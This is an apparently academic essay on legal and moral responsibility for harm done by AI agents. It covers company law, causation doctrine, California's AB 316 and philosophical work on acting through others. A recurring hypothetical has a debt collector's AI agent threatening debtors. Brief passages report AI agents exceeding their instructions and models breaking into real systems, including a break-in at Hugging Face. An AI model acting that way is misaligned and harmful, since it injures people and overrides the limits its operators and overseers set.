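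*Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case, shows how the first two can fall short. A taxi badly injured a pedestrian. The company that owned it had two cabs and the legal minimum of insurance, $10,000. The pedestrian alleged that Carlton owned shares in ten such companies, including this one, and had divided up the business to keep claims small. The court held that small assets and minimum insurance were not enough to make Carlton pay, and that if the minimum was too low, the legislature should raise it. A dissenting judge thought that legislators had never meant the minimum to protect owners who deliberately kept their companies poor. Compulsory insurance helps victims only up to the sum it covers, and an owner may treat that sum as the most they will ever have to pay.

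Insurance might also make operators more careful, if insurers charged more for dangerous agents. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report doubts about this in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. Cyber insurance is a fairly close comparison, and it does not seem to have improved companies' security much. Insurers have begun to sell policies for AI, but they may not yet have the data to tell a safe agent from a dangerous one. Insurance could still compensate victims, even if it did not make operators more careful.

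The third answer matters most when an operator uses an AI system to evade responsibility. Arbel and colleagues would normally limit an owner's loss to its stake in the A-corp, but they would not protect an owner who ordered the wrongdoing, or who carelessly or deliberately created a harmful system. Courts could also make owners pay if the owners had put too little money into the A-corp, mixed its money with their own, or used it to hide a fraud. Arbel and colleagues want courts to apply these exceptions aggressively, and say they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was necessary.

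These exceptions answer much of the objection, because they cover most operators who want a shield. They don't cover a careful owner whose agent does harm anyway. Arbel and colleagues think making this owner pay would be pointless, since the owner could not have prevented the harm. But the owner could have used fewer agents, or none. An operator who has to pay even for accidents it could not prevent has a reason to ask whether the work is worth the risk. It has less reason to ask if its losses stop at $5,000, because strangers bear the rest.

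### What a company shields

Limited companies have raised the same dispute for more than a century. Investors in early companies could lose everything they owned if the business failed, which made it hard to raise money for large ventures. According to the Future of Life Institute, legal personality and limited liability solved this problem. This reason for limiting liability is weaker for an AI entity with a single owner, which isn't trying to raise money from outside investors. It is equally weak for a wholly owned subsidiary, but courts have still protected the parent company.

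The leading English case is *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd* (1897). Aron Salomon, a boot manufacturer, sold his business to a new company. He held 20,001 of its 20,007 shares, and his wife and five children held one each. The company also owed him part of the price as a secured loan, so he ranked ahead of its ordinary creditors. When the company failed, those creditors got nothing, and the liquidator argued that the company was only Salomon under another name. The House of Lords held that a properly formed company is a different person from its owner, however few shares anybody else holds. The company shielded Salomon from its trading debts, but not from losing what he had invested in it. It also would not have shielded him if he had personally defrauded a customer.

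*Adams v Cape Industries* (1990) extended this protection to a group of companies whose product had made people ill. Cape, an English company, headed a group that mined asbestos in South Africa and sold it in the United States through a subsidiary. Workers at a factory in Texas fell ill and sued. After the first claims were settled, Cape closed the subsidiary and arranged for other companies to handle American sales. It ignored the next round of lawsuits and lost them by default, and the workers then tried to enforce the American judgment in England.

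The Court of Appeal refused to enforce the American judgment, because Cape itself had not been present in the United States. The workers had argued that Cape set up the group so that liability for its future American business would fall on some other company. The judges replied that the right to use companies in this way was "inherent in our corporate law", whether or not that was desirable. The subsidiaries therefore shielded Cape from the judgment. The court did not decide whether Cape had been careless towards the workers, so the case does not show that a subsidiary protects a parent from liability for the parent's own negligence.

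### Concealment and evasion

Courts sometimes look past a company to its owner, which lawyers call piercing the veil. For a long time it was unclear exactly when they would do this. In *Prest v Petrodel Resources* (2013), Lord Sumption, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, tried to sort the earlier cases by distinguishing two principles.

The concealment principle applies when somebody uses a company to hide who is really acting. The court only establishes who that was and applies the ordinary law to the facts, so it does not pierce the veil. The evasion principle applies when a person is already under a legal obligation, liability or restriction, and deliberately escapes it or frustrates its enforcement by putting a company he controls in the way. The court may then disregard the company, but only to take away the advantage he gained by using it.

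Sumption's examples include *Gilford Motor Co v Horne* (1933). Horne had promised his former employer not to solicit its customers, then solicited them through a company he had set up for the purpose. The court ordered both Horne and the company to stop. In *Jones v Lipman* (1962), a man who had agreed to sell a house changed his mind and transferred it to a company he controlled. The court ordered him and the company to transfer the house to the buyer. Each man already had a duty when he brought in the company, and the courts did not let him use the company to avoid it.

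Prest was a divorce case. Michael Prest, a wealthy oil trader, owed his former wife a large sum, and companies he controlled owned several houses in London. The Supreme Court refused to pierce the veil, because he had not put the houses into the companies to avoid any obligation to her. It still awarded her the houses, because he had provided the money for them and the companies held them on trust for him. The companies therefore did not protect the houses from her claim, even though the court treated them as separate persons throughout. Sumption thought courts would seldom need the evasion principle, because a more ordinary rule would usually be enough, as it was here.

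Not all the other judges accepted his scheme. Lady Hale doubted that every earlier case would fit under concealment or evasion, and preferred to see them as cases where courts stopped people from using companies to take unfair advantage of others. Her approach would favour victims more, but its results would be harder to predict.

The evasion principle applies only to duties and liabilities that already exist, which is why *Adams* and *Horne* can both be right. Horne tried to escape a duty he already had, whereas Cape arranged for another company to incur liabilities that did not yet exist. An operator who deploys an AI system through a separate company could be in either position, depending on what the operator owed, and to whom, when it set the company up.

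In *Hurstwood Properties v Rossendale Borough Council* (2021), the Supreme Court dealt with empty companies by interpreting the tax statute. Owners of vacant buildings had leased them to companies with no assets, which then became liable for the local property tax and never paid it. The court would not apply the evasion principle, because the tax fell due afresh each day and the owners had not escaped any that they already owed. But the tax fell on whoever was "entitled to possession" of the building, and the court held that Parliament could not have meant a company that had no real control of the building and existed only to avoid the tax. The councils could therefore pursue the owners, even though the companies remained separate legal persons.

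### The parent's own duty

A court can also hold a parent company liable for its own wrongdoing, as the Court of Appeal did in *Chandler v Cape* (2012). About fifty years earlier, David Chandler had worked for one of Cape's English subsidiaries, loading bricks near an asbestos factory with open sides. When he developed asbestosis, the subsidiary no longer existed, and it had held no insurance that covered the disease. The court made Cape pay because Cape knew more than the subsidiary about the dangers of asbestos, knew how the factory operated, and had taken charge of some of the group's health and safety policy. Cape was still not responsible for the subsidiary's debts as an employer, but by involving itself in the workers' safety it had taken on a duty of its own.

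In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), Zambian villagers said that a copper mine had poisoned their water, and they sued the company that ran it and that company's parent in the English courts. The Supreme Court held that there was no special test for parent companies. It asked how far the parent had taken over, supervised or advised on the work that did the harm. A parent might also owe a duty because it had publicly claimed to supervise its subsidiary and then failed to. *Okpabi v Royal Dutch Shell* (2021) applied this to oil pollution in Nigeria and added that formal control of the subsidiary is not decisive, since a parent may have control and not use it, or run part of the work without having it. Both rulings were preliminary. Operating through subsidiaries did not prevent the parents from being sued in England, but the court did not decide whether the parents would have to pay.

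This rule gives a parent company some reason to stay out of its subsidiary's affairs. If Cape had known less and advised less, Chandler might have lost. An operator could likewise try to avoid responsibility by putting its AI agent in a subsidiary, leaving the agent alone, and never checking what it does.

That would be harder with an AI agent than with a mine. Cape's subsidiary had its own managers, who could run a factory without the parent's help. A company whose only worker is an AI agent needs someone to choose the agent, give it a goal and pay for its computing. If the parent's employees do these things, the parent is running the activity, which is the involvement that mattered in *Vedanta*. This argument would be harder to make about an A-corp that set its own goals, because the owner might have very little to do after the first day.

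### A chatbot as a separate party

Operators have occasionally suggested that their software should itself be responsible for what it does, with no company involved. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that said the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference, and Moffatt took the airline to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia.

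In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

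The chatbot did not shield Air Canada from liability, and it is hard to see how the argument that it was a separate entity could have worked. If the chatbot was part of the website, its answer was the airline's own statement. If it was more like an employee at a ticket desk, the airline would normally be responsible for what it told customers on the job. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the separate-entity argument was the tribunal's interpretation of what Air Canada had said. But the reasoning is sound, and it was not new. In *Ferguson v British Gas* (2009), British Gas had sent a former customer threatening letters about money she did not owe, and it pointed out that a computer had generated them. The English Court of Appeal refused to dismiss her harassment claim, and one judge replied that real people were responsible for programming the computer.

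Later rulings have taken a similar approach. Two weeks after *Moffatt*, a court in Kiel, Germany, decided a case about a business-information website whose software had wrongly announced that a company was about to be struck off the register for lack of assets. The operator blamed the automated process, but the court held the operator directly responsible because it had chosen to publish information that way.

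In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a job applicant claimed that Workday's screening software had rejected him because of his race, age and disability. A federal court in California allowed the case to go ahead on the theory that Workday was an agent of the employers, who had delegated the job of rejecting applicants to its software. Under this theory, the agent is the company that supplied the software, not the software itself. If the theory succeeds, someone harmed by an AI system's decision will be able to sue the system's supplier as well as the company that used it.

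### The thinly funded collection company

Now suppose the debt collector forms a subsidiary, puts $5,000 into it, and makes it the owner of the AI agent. The subsidiary makes the calls, and the debt collector keeps nearly all the fees. The agent threatens the woman and she wins her case, but a few other debtors sued first and the subsidiary has no money left.

She might not need company law. The US Act defines a debt collector to include anyone who regularly collects debts owed to others "directly or indirectly". A firm that takes on debts from lenders and has its own subsidiary make the calls seems to fit that definition. As in *Hurstwood*, a court could then bring the firm within the statute by reading it sensibly, while still treating the subsidiary as a separate legal person.

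If that failed and an English court applied Lord Sumption's principles, the result would depend on the obligations the firm already had. Suppose a court had ordered the firm to stop threatening debtors, and the firm then moved the agent into the subsidiary to continue the threats. That is evasion, and the firm would be in the same position as Horne. The same would be true if the firm already owed damages to debtors and moved its money into a new company to avoid paying them.

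Without an earlier order or debt, her case is less certain. She could argue that the law already forbade the firm to threaten debtors, and that it used the subsidiary to get round this existing restriction. The firm would answer that it had threatened nobody, that it had arranged for any future liability to fall on another company, as *Adams* allows, and that she had no claim against anyone until she received the call. Sumption's wording gives her some support, since it covers restrictions as well as debts. But *Horne* and *Lipman* both concerned a promise to a particular person, and after *Hurstwood* a court would probably be reluctant to treat a general ban as enough.

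In the version where the firm gave the order, she would not have to win that argument, because the firm itself took part in the wrong. Under the concealment principle, a court would only have to find out who gave the order, and a subsidiary with no staff would do little to hide that.

If the firm knew about the threats (the expected version) or avoided finding out (the unexamined version), it was at least as involved as Cape was in Chandler's factory. But *Chandler*, *Vedanta* and *Okpabi* concerned disease and pollution, and English courts seldom award damages for fear or distress caused by carelessness alone. She would do better to rely on a law against harassment, as Ferguson did, and argue that the firm was responsible for a course of conduct that it had set up and knew about or ought to have known about.

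The subsidiary protects the firm best when the harm was unforeseen, because the firm was careful and may not have been at fault. Unless the statute treats the firm as the collector, she can claim only against a subsidiary with no assets. Declaring the agent a legal person would not help her then, but she could be paid if the legislature had required the subsidiary to carry enough insurance before making its first call.

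## Whether an AI's choice breaks the legal chain of causation

A firm that deploys an AI agent itself, without a subsidiary, can still argue that it did not cause the harm. The firm gave the agent a telephone and a target, but it may say that the agent's choice to make the threat was the real cause. Lawyers call a later event that replaces an earlier cause an intervening act, and say that it breaks the chain of causation. Criminal courts often accept this argument when a human being freely makes the later choice, but it is much less clear why they should accept it for a machine.

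### Factual and legal cause

Courts usually consider causation in two stages. They start with factual cause, asking whether the harm would have happened but for what the defendant did. In *R v White* (1910), a man poisoned his mother's milk, intending to kill her, but she died of an unrelated heart attack before the poison could work. He had not caused her death, because she would have died without the poison.

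This test is too broad. Simester (2017), in *Causation in (Criminal) Law*, points out that a killer's grandmother helped bring about the killing by having children, but nobody would say she caused it. Courts therefore also require legal cause, a connection close enough to justify holding the defendant responsible. They consider intervening acts at this second stage.

An AI system can make even factual cause hard to prove. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which recommends law reforms for England and Wales, notes that nobody may know why a system produced a particular output. If the woman in the debt-collector case sued for negligence, she would have to show that the firm's carelessness made a difference, and she might struggle to prove that better testing would have prevented the threat. She could much more easily show that using the agent made a difference,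 because she would not have had the call without it.

### Free, deliberate and informed acts

The best-known rule on intervening acts comes from *Causation in the Law*, by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this rule, "the free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility if the second person intends to exploit the situation the first created and is not acting in concert with him.

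*R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007) shows how far the rule goes. *Causing trouble* (2007), a post on a New Zealand criminal law blog, quotes the facts from the judgment. Marco Bosque wanted something to make him sleep, so Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and gave it to him. Bosque injected himself and soon died. The House of Lords quashed Kennedy's conviction for manslaughter because Bosque had chosen to inject himself and knew what he was doing. The judges also overruled a case in which the defendant had held a belt tight round the user's arm during the injection.

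Kennedy had prepared the syringe, so he could easily have foreseen the injection, but this made no difference. The judges said that the criminal law generally treats informed adults of sound mind as "autonomous beings able to make their own decisions". They mentioned exceptions for the young, the vulnerable and people who are not fully responsible for their actions, and for cases of duress, necessity, deception and mistake. Cherkassky objected in the *Journal of Criminal Law* in 2008 that the decision did not fit the established rules on foreseeability and intervening acts.

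Later cases have made it harder to show that a choice was free. In *R v Rebelo* (2021), a man had sold DNP, a toxic chemical that some people take to lose weight, to a young woman with an eating disorder, and it killed her. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for manslaughter. Her decision to take it would have replaced his conduct as the cause only if the decision was, or might have been, fully free, voluntary and informed.

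*Voluntary euthanasia individual autonomy and the chain of causation*, a post by the barristers' chambers 6KBW, describes a more extreme case, *R v Wallace* (2018). A woman threw sulphuric acid at her former partner, leaving him paralysed and terribly injured, and he later chose euthanasia in Belgium. According to a textbook update from Oxford University Press (2018), his request and the doctors' actions were so closely connected to her attack that they were not truly free and voluntary. A considered decision, even one involving doctors, therefore does not always break the chain of causation.

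The Court of Appeal's *R v. Benjamin Field* (2026) concerned what a person must know for a choice to be informed. Peter Farquhar, aged 69, died in 2015, probably from a sedative combined with whisky. The prosecution alleged that Field had given him the whisky, intending to kill him. The trial judge told the jury that Farquhar's decision to drink it was informed only if he knew of that intention, and the jury convicted Field of murder. In April 2026 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. It held that Field's secret intention did not make the decision uninformed, because Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky. It also faulted the judge's directions to the jury about the sedative. The court ordered a retrial, but gave the prosecution leave to appeal to the Supreme Court, because an earlier panel had decided the opposite in the same case.

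### Foreseeable events and ordinary ones

Civil courts are less willing than criminal courts to excuse a wrong because of someone else's later choice. In one of Simester's examples, a man beats someone unconscious and leaves him in a dangerous part of the city, where a member of a rival gang shoots him dead. In criminal law the first attacker has not killed him, even if he foresaw the shooting, but in a civil claim he would typically be liable for the death. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator went out for two hours and left his customer's front door unlocked. A thief walked in, and the decorator had to pay for the stolen goods.

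American civil courts generally ask whether the later act was foreseeable, or whether it was one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), a bulldozer's owners had left it unlocked on high ground. Some young men started it, could not stop it and abandoned it, and it crashed through a house. California's Supreme Court held that the owners could be liable, because they should have guarded against people meddling with it. On this approach, a debt collector that gives its AI agent a target for recovering money would struggle to argue that the agent's threat to a debtor broke the chain of causation, because threats are one of the main risks of pressing people for money.

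The House of Lords used another test in *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority* (1998). A company kept diesel in a tank beside a river. The tank had a wall around it to contain spills, but the company had run a pipe from it to a drum outside the wall, and the tap had no lock. Somebody opened the tap, and the diesel ran into the river. Nobody found out who, but the company had local opponents, and a public inquiry about a disputed footpath was due the next day. The judges held that the company had committed the offence of causing pollution, even if a stranger had opened the tap on purpose.

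Lord Hoffmann, who gave the main speech, said that a vandal and a company can both cause the same spill, so magistrates should not look for a single cause. They should ask whether the vandal's act was a normal fact of life or something extraordinary. If it was normal, the company had caused the pollution, even if it could not have foreseen that someone would vandalise its own tank.

This is hard to reconcile with *Kennedy*, since a vandal's act is as free and deliberate as a drug user's. The judges in *Kennedy* explained that *Empress* had not laid down general rules of causation. The *Empress* test was for a pollution offence that requires no proof of fault, where Parliament wanted companies to guard against other people's misconduct. So the same later act may break the chain of causation for one offence but not for another.

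The High Court's *Express Ltd. (t/a Express Dairies Distribution) v Environment Agency* (2003) applied the test to an accident inside the defendant's own equipment. A tyre burst on a milk tanker. Debris knocked a mudguard loose, the mudguard hit a safety rail, and the rail sheared off a pipe. About 4,000 litres of milk escaped, and some of it reached a brook. The company's technical director had never seen a burst tyre detach such a rail. The court held that the chain was unbroken, because everything had followed from driving that tanker on that road. Lady Justice Hale pointed out that Lord Hoffmann had been discussing natural events and the acts of third parties. (The company still won its appeal on a different point, about emergencies.)

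### Where an AI agent fits

When the intervener is not a free and informed human being, criminal courts generally ask whether the intervention was extraordinary. In a 1986 New Zealand case, a man knocked a woman unconscious and left her on a beach below the high-water mark, where the tide drowned her. The court held that he had caused her death, because tides are ordinary events. In an 1880 Kentucky case, a man shot someone who then caught scarlet fever from the surgeon and died of it. The court treated the infection as a coincidence, so the gunman was not held to have caused the death.

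Animals are treated like the tide, and their ordinary behaviour does not break the chain. A guard dog biting a visitor is ordinary. But if a stray dog had dragged the woman down the beach into the water, Simester thinks a court might have acquitted her attacker. Young children cannot make the kind of choice that breaks the chain under *Kennedy*, which is why the mother in *R v Michael* was still guilty even though a five-year-old gave her baby the laudanum. The tanker case suggests that a breakdown in the defendant's own equipment does not count as an intervention.

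An AI agent that threatens a debtor after a strange series of steps is more like the tanker than the stranger at the tap. The steps may be unprecedented, but they are all part of an operation that the firm started. Even if a court treated the agent's conduct as separate from that operation, the firm would have to show that the conduct was extraordinary. That would be difficult after so many published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions.

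A firm that had seen threats in its own trials would find it even harder to argue that the AI's choice broke the chain of causation. Simester explains that even an extraordinary event does not break the chain if the defendant foresaw it or was counting on it. For example, if someone ties up a victim where he has reason to expect a tree to fall, he cannot call its fall a coincidence. An operator that deploys an agent *because* it occasionally does something outrageous is in the same position, however rarely that happens.

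The operator might instead argue that its own influence had faded, since an agent may take thousands of steps and pass work to other agents. Simester compares fading influence to dropping a ping-pong ball into a turbulent stream that later divides. You can choose where the ball goes in, but after a while the current determines which channel it takes. Unlike the ball, an agent with a target keeps adjusting its steps to meet it, so the firm's choice of target can still shape what the agent does at the thousandth step.

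Under *Kennedy*, an agent's choice would break the chain only if it were free, deliberate and informed. An agent may already meet part of this test, since it may know that it is speaking to a real debtor and that no arrest is planned, and its recorded reasoning may show that it chose the threat in order to get paid. After *Field*, it would not also need to know why its operator wanted the call made. But many agents would not meet even this part of the test. Anthropic's models broke into real systems after being told that they were in a simulation, and a human deceived in that way would probably not count as informed.

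Freedom is the harder requirement. Simester says that what matters is whether the *defendant* caused the later person's choice. The choice can still have other causes, as human choices do. Glanville Williams, a criminal lawyer quoted in *Kennedy*, wrote that urging someone to do something does not cause it in the way that putting a kettle on the stove causes the water to boil. A person can consider the urging and reject it for reasons of their own. An AI agent can sometimes refuse an instruction too, but its developer trained it to refuse some things and not others, and its operator chose its goal and can replace it if it refuses too often. A person under that much control would not seem very free, so the agent does not seem very free either.

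For its choice to break the chain of causation, an AI agent would at least need aims that its operator had not given it and could not simply change, and the ability to act on them against the operator's wishes. A court would also have to regard it as able to answer for its choices, like an adult of sound mind. The law currently treats AI systems as objects, so no AI agent meets this last condition.

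Even an agent that met every condition might not relieve its operator of responsibility. Hart and Honoré's rule applies to someone who exploits a situation without acting in concert with the person who created it. Bosque injected himself for his own purposes, but a collection agent makes its calls for the firm. The rule would fit better if the agent abandoned debt collection and used the firm's telephone for its own purposes.

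### The accomplice problem

If an AI agent did one day make free and informed choices, its operator would look less like a perpetrator and more like an accomplice. Williams thought the law needed the category of accomplice because free choices break the chain of causation: "Principals cause, accomplices encourage (or otherwise influence) or help." If they did not, anyone who talked another person into a crime would have caused it himself, and the law could convict him without a separate rule for accomplices.

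But a person can normally be an accomplice only if someone else commits a crime. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court described an accomplice as someone who encourages or assists another person to commit an offence. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot commit an offence. If the agent's choice also broke the chain of causation, the operator would have neither caused the harm nor assisted a crime.

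Kennedy benefited from the same gap. He had helped Bosque inject heroin, but injecting yourself with heroin is not an offence in England, so he was not an accomplice either. *Causing trouble* notes that he could have been guilty in a country where using the drug is a crime.

If the agent is not free and informed, its choice does not break the chain of causation, and an operator who intended the harm is the perpetrator. The operator could escape responsibility only if a court treated the agent as a responsible adult in deciding who caused the harm, but as an object in deciding who committed the crime. A judge would have good reason to reject such a convenient combination. *Kennedy* shows that it is not absurd, since Bosque's choice was free and yet was no crime. But Bosque's choice affected his own body, and the judges' respect for a person's decisions about himself is a poor reason to excuse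 someone who sends a machine to frighten others.

Several laws avoid the problem. The Rome Statute and the German rule on acting through another apply whether or not the intermediary is innocent. Under a 2024 Utah law, a person may be guilty of an offence if they intentionally prompt or otherwise cause a generative AI system to commit it, so a prosecutor there does not need to find a guilty principal.

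English law partly supports holding the operator responsible. In *R v Millward* (1994), an employer sent an employee out in a vehicle with a defective trailer hitch, and the trailer came off and killed someone. The employee was not guilty, but the court upheld the employer's conviction for bringing about the forbidden act. The Serious Crime Act 2007 also makes it an offence to encourage or assist a crime, even if nobody goes on to commit it. It is uncertain whether either rule applies when software performs the act.

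In the United States, section 2(b) of Title 18, which covers willfully causing an act, works well as long as courts regard the AI system as a tool. If they came to regard it as choosing freely, a defence lawyer could argue that nobody causes a free choice. The innocent-agent doctrine has a similar weakness, because it depends on the intermediary being innocent or irresponsible. An operator could therefore still escape liability where a crime requires the defendant to have caused something and no statute like Utah's applies, but only by acting through an AI system quite unlike today's.

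### California's AB 316

California has barred this argument in civil cases, but not in criminal trials. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule covers operators as well as developers.

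The Act still allows defendants to raise any other defence, including with evidence about causation or foreseeability, and to show that another person or entity was partly at fault. A debt collector may not argue that the agent made the threat on its own, but it may argue that nobody could have foreseen the threat or that the developer sold it a defective agent.

Supporters thought the rule was obvious but worth writing down. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to the governor from one of the bill's sponsors, compared AI companies to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who cannot shift the blame to the dog. It added that without the bill, companies would spend years litigating the point. The institute also said, in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, that courts took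 25 years to apply ordinary product liability to Amazon's marketplace.

Industry groups opposed early versions of AB 316. TechNet, which represents technology companies, feared that the bill would prevent defendants from discussing foreseeability, careful design or user mistakes, and so make them liable without fault. Chamber of Progress objected that the bill limited what defendants could argue before it was settled when victims could sue. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their case. The Senate then amended the bill, which ended the opposition, according to the Children's Advocacy Institute. The legislature passed it unanimously.

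The amendments seem to have weakened the bill considerably. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill was meant to stop defendants from arguing that an AI system had acted unforeseeably, but the Act as passed expressly lets them offer evidence that it did. A well-advised company can therefore present much the same facts as part of a different defense, as long as it does not claim that the agent's autonomy is itself an excuse. The Act still prevents a defendant from arguing that its agent's choice breaks the chain of causation as a free and informed person's would. But civil courts were already unlikely to accept that argument, since they hold employers liable for wrongs that employees freely commit at work.

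As of June 2025, the Senate committee knew of no defendant who had used the argument successfully. It cited the case over Air Canada's chatbot as a failed attempt. The Act could matter in California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. If it applies, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that its agents acted autonomously. But the Act may not apply, because it refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the plaintiff here is the state. Even if it does apply, OpenAI could still dispute the state's claim that the attack was foreseeable.

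### Other jurisdictions

Utah has a similar rule for some consumer cases. Since 2024, a business accused of breaking the state's consumer protection laws has not been able to defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the unlawful statement or did the unlawful act.

England has no such statute. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges, has issued a statement on liability for harm done by AI, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The taskforce starts from the premise that an AI system cannot itself be liable, but says that people and businesses can be liable for harm linked to its use.

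The Law Commission is less sure that existing law will always be enough, although its paper makes no proposals. It accepts that a defendant might argue that an AI system's unpredicted output was an intervening cause. It imagines a household robot that has passed a huge number of safety tests and then injures a baby while cleaning. Nobody knows whether the robot mistook the baby for rubbish or decided that the house would stay cleaner without it. The manufacturer might say that no one could have foreseen this, but in negligence even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and there is an obvious risk that a machine moving around a baby will hurt it.

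This reasoning may be too broad. The Law Commission observes that "with AI, unexpected outcomes are expected", which could make every harm done by an AI system foreseeable. A victim would still have to prove carelessness, so a firm that had tested its agent thoroughly might not be liable. The Law Commission does not regard that outcome as a special failing of AI law, since people already suffer many harms for which nobody is liable.

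The European Union has reduced the need to prove carelessness, but mainly in claims against manufacturers. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A manufacturer must pay for injuries and certain other damage caused by a defect, even if it was not careless. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the amount the manufacturer owes. This could help the injured baby's family. It would probably not help the woman who got the call, unless the fright had made her ill and she could show that the agent was defective.

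## Whether acting through another lessens moral responsibility

How much blame a firm deserves is a separate question from whether it legally caused a threat. Philosophers have mostly discussed blame using cases with human intermediaries, who can refuse. If someone who gets a free adult to do harm is as much to blame as someone who does it alone, an operator that uses something less free is unlikely to have a better excuse.

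### Causing what someone else chooses

In 1985 the American criminal lawyer Sanford Kadish argued, much as Glanville Williams did, that we talk about people's choices differently from natural events. We say that a spark causes a fire, but not that a man who suggests a robbery causes it, because the robber could have said no. Kadish wrote that voluntary actions "cannot be said to be caused" (quoted in Bazargan-Forward, 2016, *Accountability and Intervening Agency*). On this account, a man who acts through someone else is responsible for taking part in that person's wrong, not for causing the harm.

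Joel Feinberg argued in a 1960s paper, "Causing Voluntary Actions", that one person can cause another's voluntary action. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, agrees and points out that asking for directions would otherwise make little sense. The person you ask answers freely, but your question caused the answer. Or suppose a man poisons someone's food, and a bystander with the antidote decides not to use it. The bystander could have prevented the death, but the poisoner still caused it.

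Feinberg insisted that "there can be no such thing as vicarious guilt", meaning that nobody is to blame simply because someone else did wrong. Someone who acts through another person is still to blame for what he himself did to bring the harm about.

In *Complicity and Causality*, Gardner (2007) replied more directly to Kadish that if you pay a hitman to kill your enemy, you cause the killing. You cause it even though the hitman might change his mind, just as throwing a ball can have effects even though the wind might change after you let go. But Gardner denies that you are the killer, because you cannot kill by getting another killer to do it, and the same is true of torturing and enslaving. The hitman killed your enemy and you caused him to, so you each have your own wrong to justify.

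Whether someone is a principal or an accomplice affects how we describe what they did, but not necessarily how bad it was. Gardner is inclined to think that, other things being equal, we should care as much about avoiding a murder by someone else as about not committing one ourselves. The distinction also helps an operator very little, because the operator could be a mere accomplice only if its AI agent had itself committed a wrong that it had to justify.

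Gardner also discusses an arms dealer who says that if he doesn't sell the weapons, somebody else will. A debt collector might similarly say that if it didn't use an agent that threatens debtors, its competitors would. Gardner answers that the dealer must justify his own sales. The dealer could do so by pointing to other dealers' sales that he prevents, but only if he sold weapons in order to prevent them, and a dealer who sells for money does not.

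### Sharing responsibility without dividing it

How responsible someone is for a harm depends on what he did, what he knew, how freely he acted and how his act led to the harm. None of this changes merely because another person is responsible too. In 1985 the philosopher Michael Zimmerman attacked the common way of talking that treats each harm as having a fixed amount of responsibility, so that a larger share for one person leaves less for everyone else. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither can claim to be only half to blame.

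Compensation is a fixed total that can be divided among those responsible. If the firm pays for everything the woman in the debt-collector case has lost, the developer may owe her nothing. The firm's payment does not make the developer any less to blame, but the way compensation works may explain why people mistakenly treat blame as a fixed total too.

Zimmerman applied the same reasoning to people who intervene between an act and its result, and concluded that they have no special effect on responsibility. Other people's actions are often hard to foresee and control, which can make someone less responsible for the results of his own act, but the same is true of the weather. Suppose the firm orders its agent to threaten debtors, and the agent crashes before making a call. A hacker restarts it out of spite, and it makes the threats. The firm seems less responsible than if its plan had worked,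 because the plan had failed and an unrelated event revived it. The firm would seem less responsible in the same way if a power surge had restarted the agent. A power surge cannot take over anyone's responsibility, so the hacker need not have taken over any of the firm's.

Blomberg tests the idea with two imagined murders. In one, a man called Stringer wants Mouzone dead and shoots him. In the other, Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the partner of a man called Omar, who believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, expecting him to take revenge. Omar could resist the urge, but he freely decides to kill Mouzone and does so. Stringer has an 80% chance of success in both cases.

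Blomberg argues that Stringer is fully to blame for the killing in both cases, although Omar is also fully to blame in the second. Stringer freely moves part of his body both times, first his finger and then his lips. He intends and expects this to lead to Mouzone's death, and Mouzone dies roughly as Stringer planned. If that is enough to make Stringer blameworthy when a bullet carries out his plan, it is hard to see why it should not be enough when a person does.

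The argument assumes that we can blame people for results that depend partly on luck, since a bird might have flown in front of the bullet. Some philosophers reject this and would blame Stringer only for trying to kill Mouzone. But they would have to say the same about both cases, so on their view people who act through others are no less to blame than people who act directly.

Blomberg's conclusion is about someone who, like Stringer, intends the death. Blomberg thinks that someone who brings about another person's wrong through recklessness or carelessness is only partly to blame for it. And if Omar kills with a brutality that Stringer had no reason to expect, Stringer is not to blame for the brutality. Similarly, a firm that orders its agent to threaten debtors with arrest may be less to blame if the agent unexpectedly threatens to hurt their children.

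### Agents designed to do wrong

Stringer had to work with Omar as he found him, but someone designed the debt collector's agent. Philosophers have imagined people designed or controlled by others, usually to argue about free will.

Alfred Mele's best-known example involves Diana, a supremely intelligent being in a universe where the past and the laws of nature determine everything. Diana creates a zygote, or fertilised egg, in a woman, having worked out that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will perform a particular act thirty years later. Ernie grows up with excellent self-control, thinks the matter over, judges that the act is best and performs it. The *zygote argument* is that Ernie is not responsible, because Diana set him up, and that he does not differ in any important way from an ordinary person in such a universe, so no one there is responsible for anything. Philosophers have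 challenged both premises.

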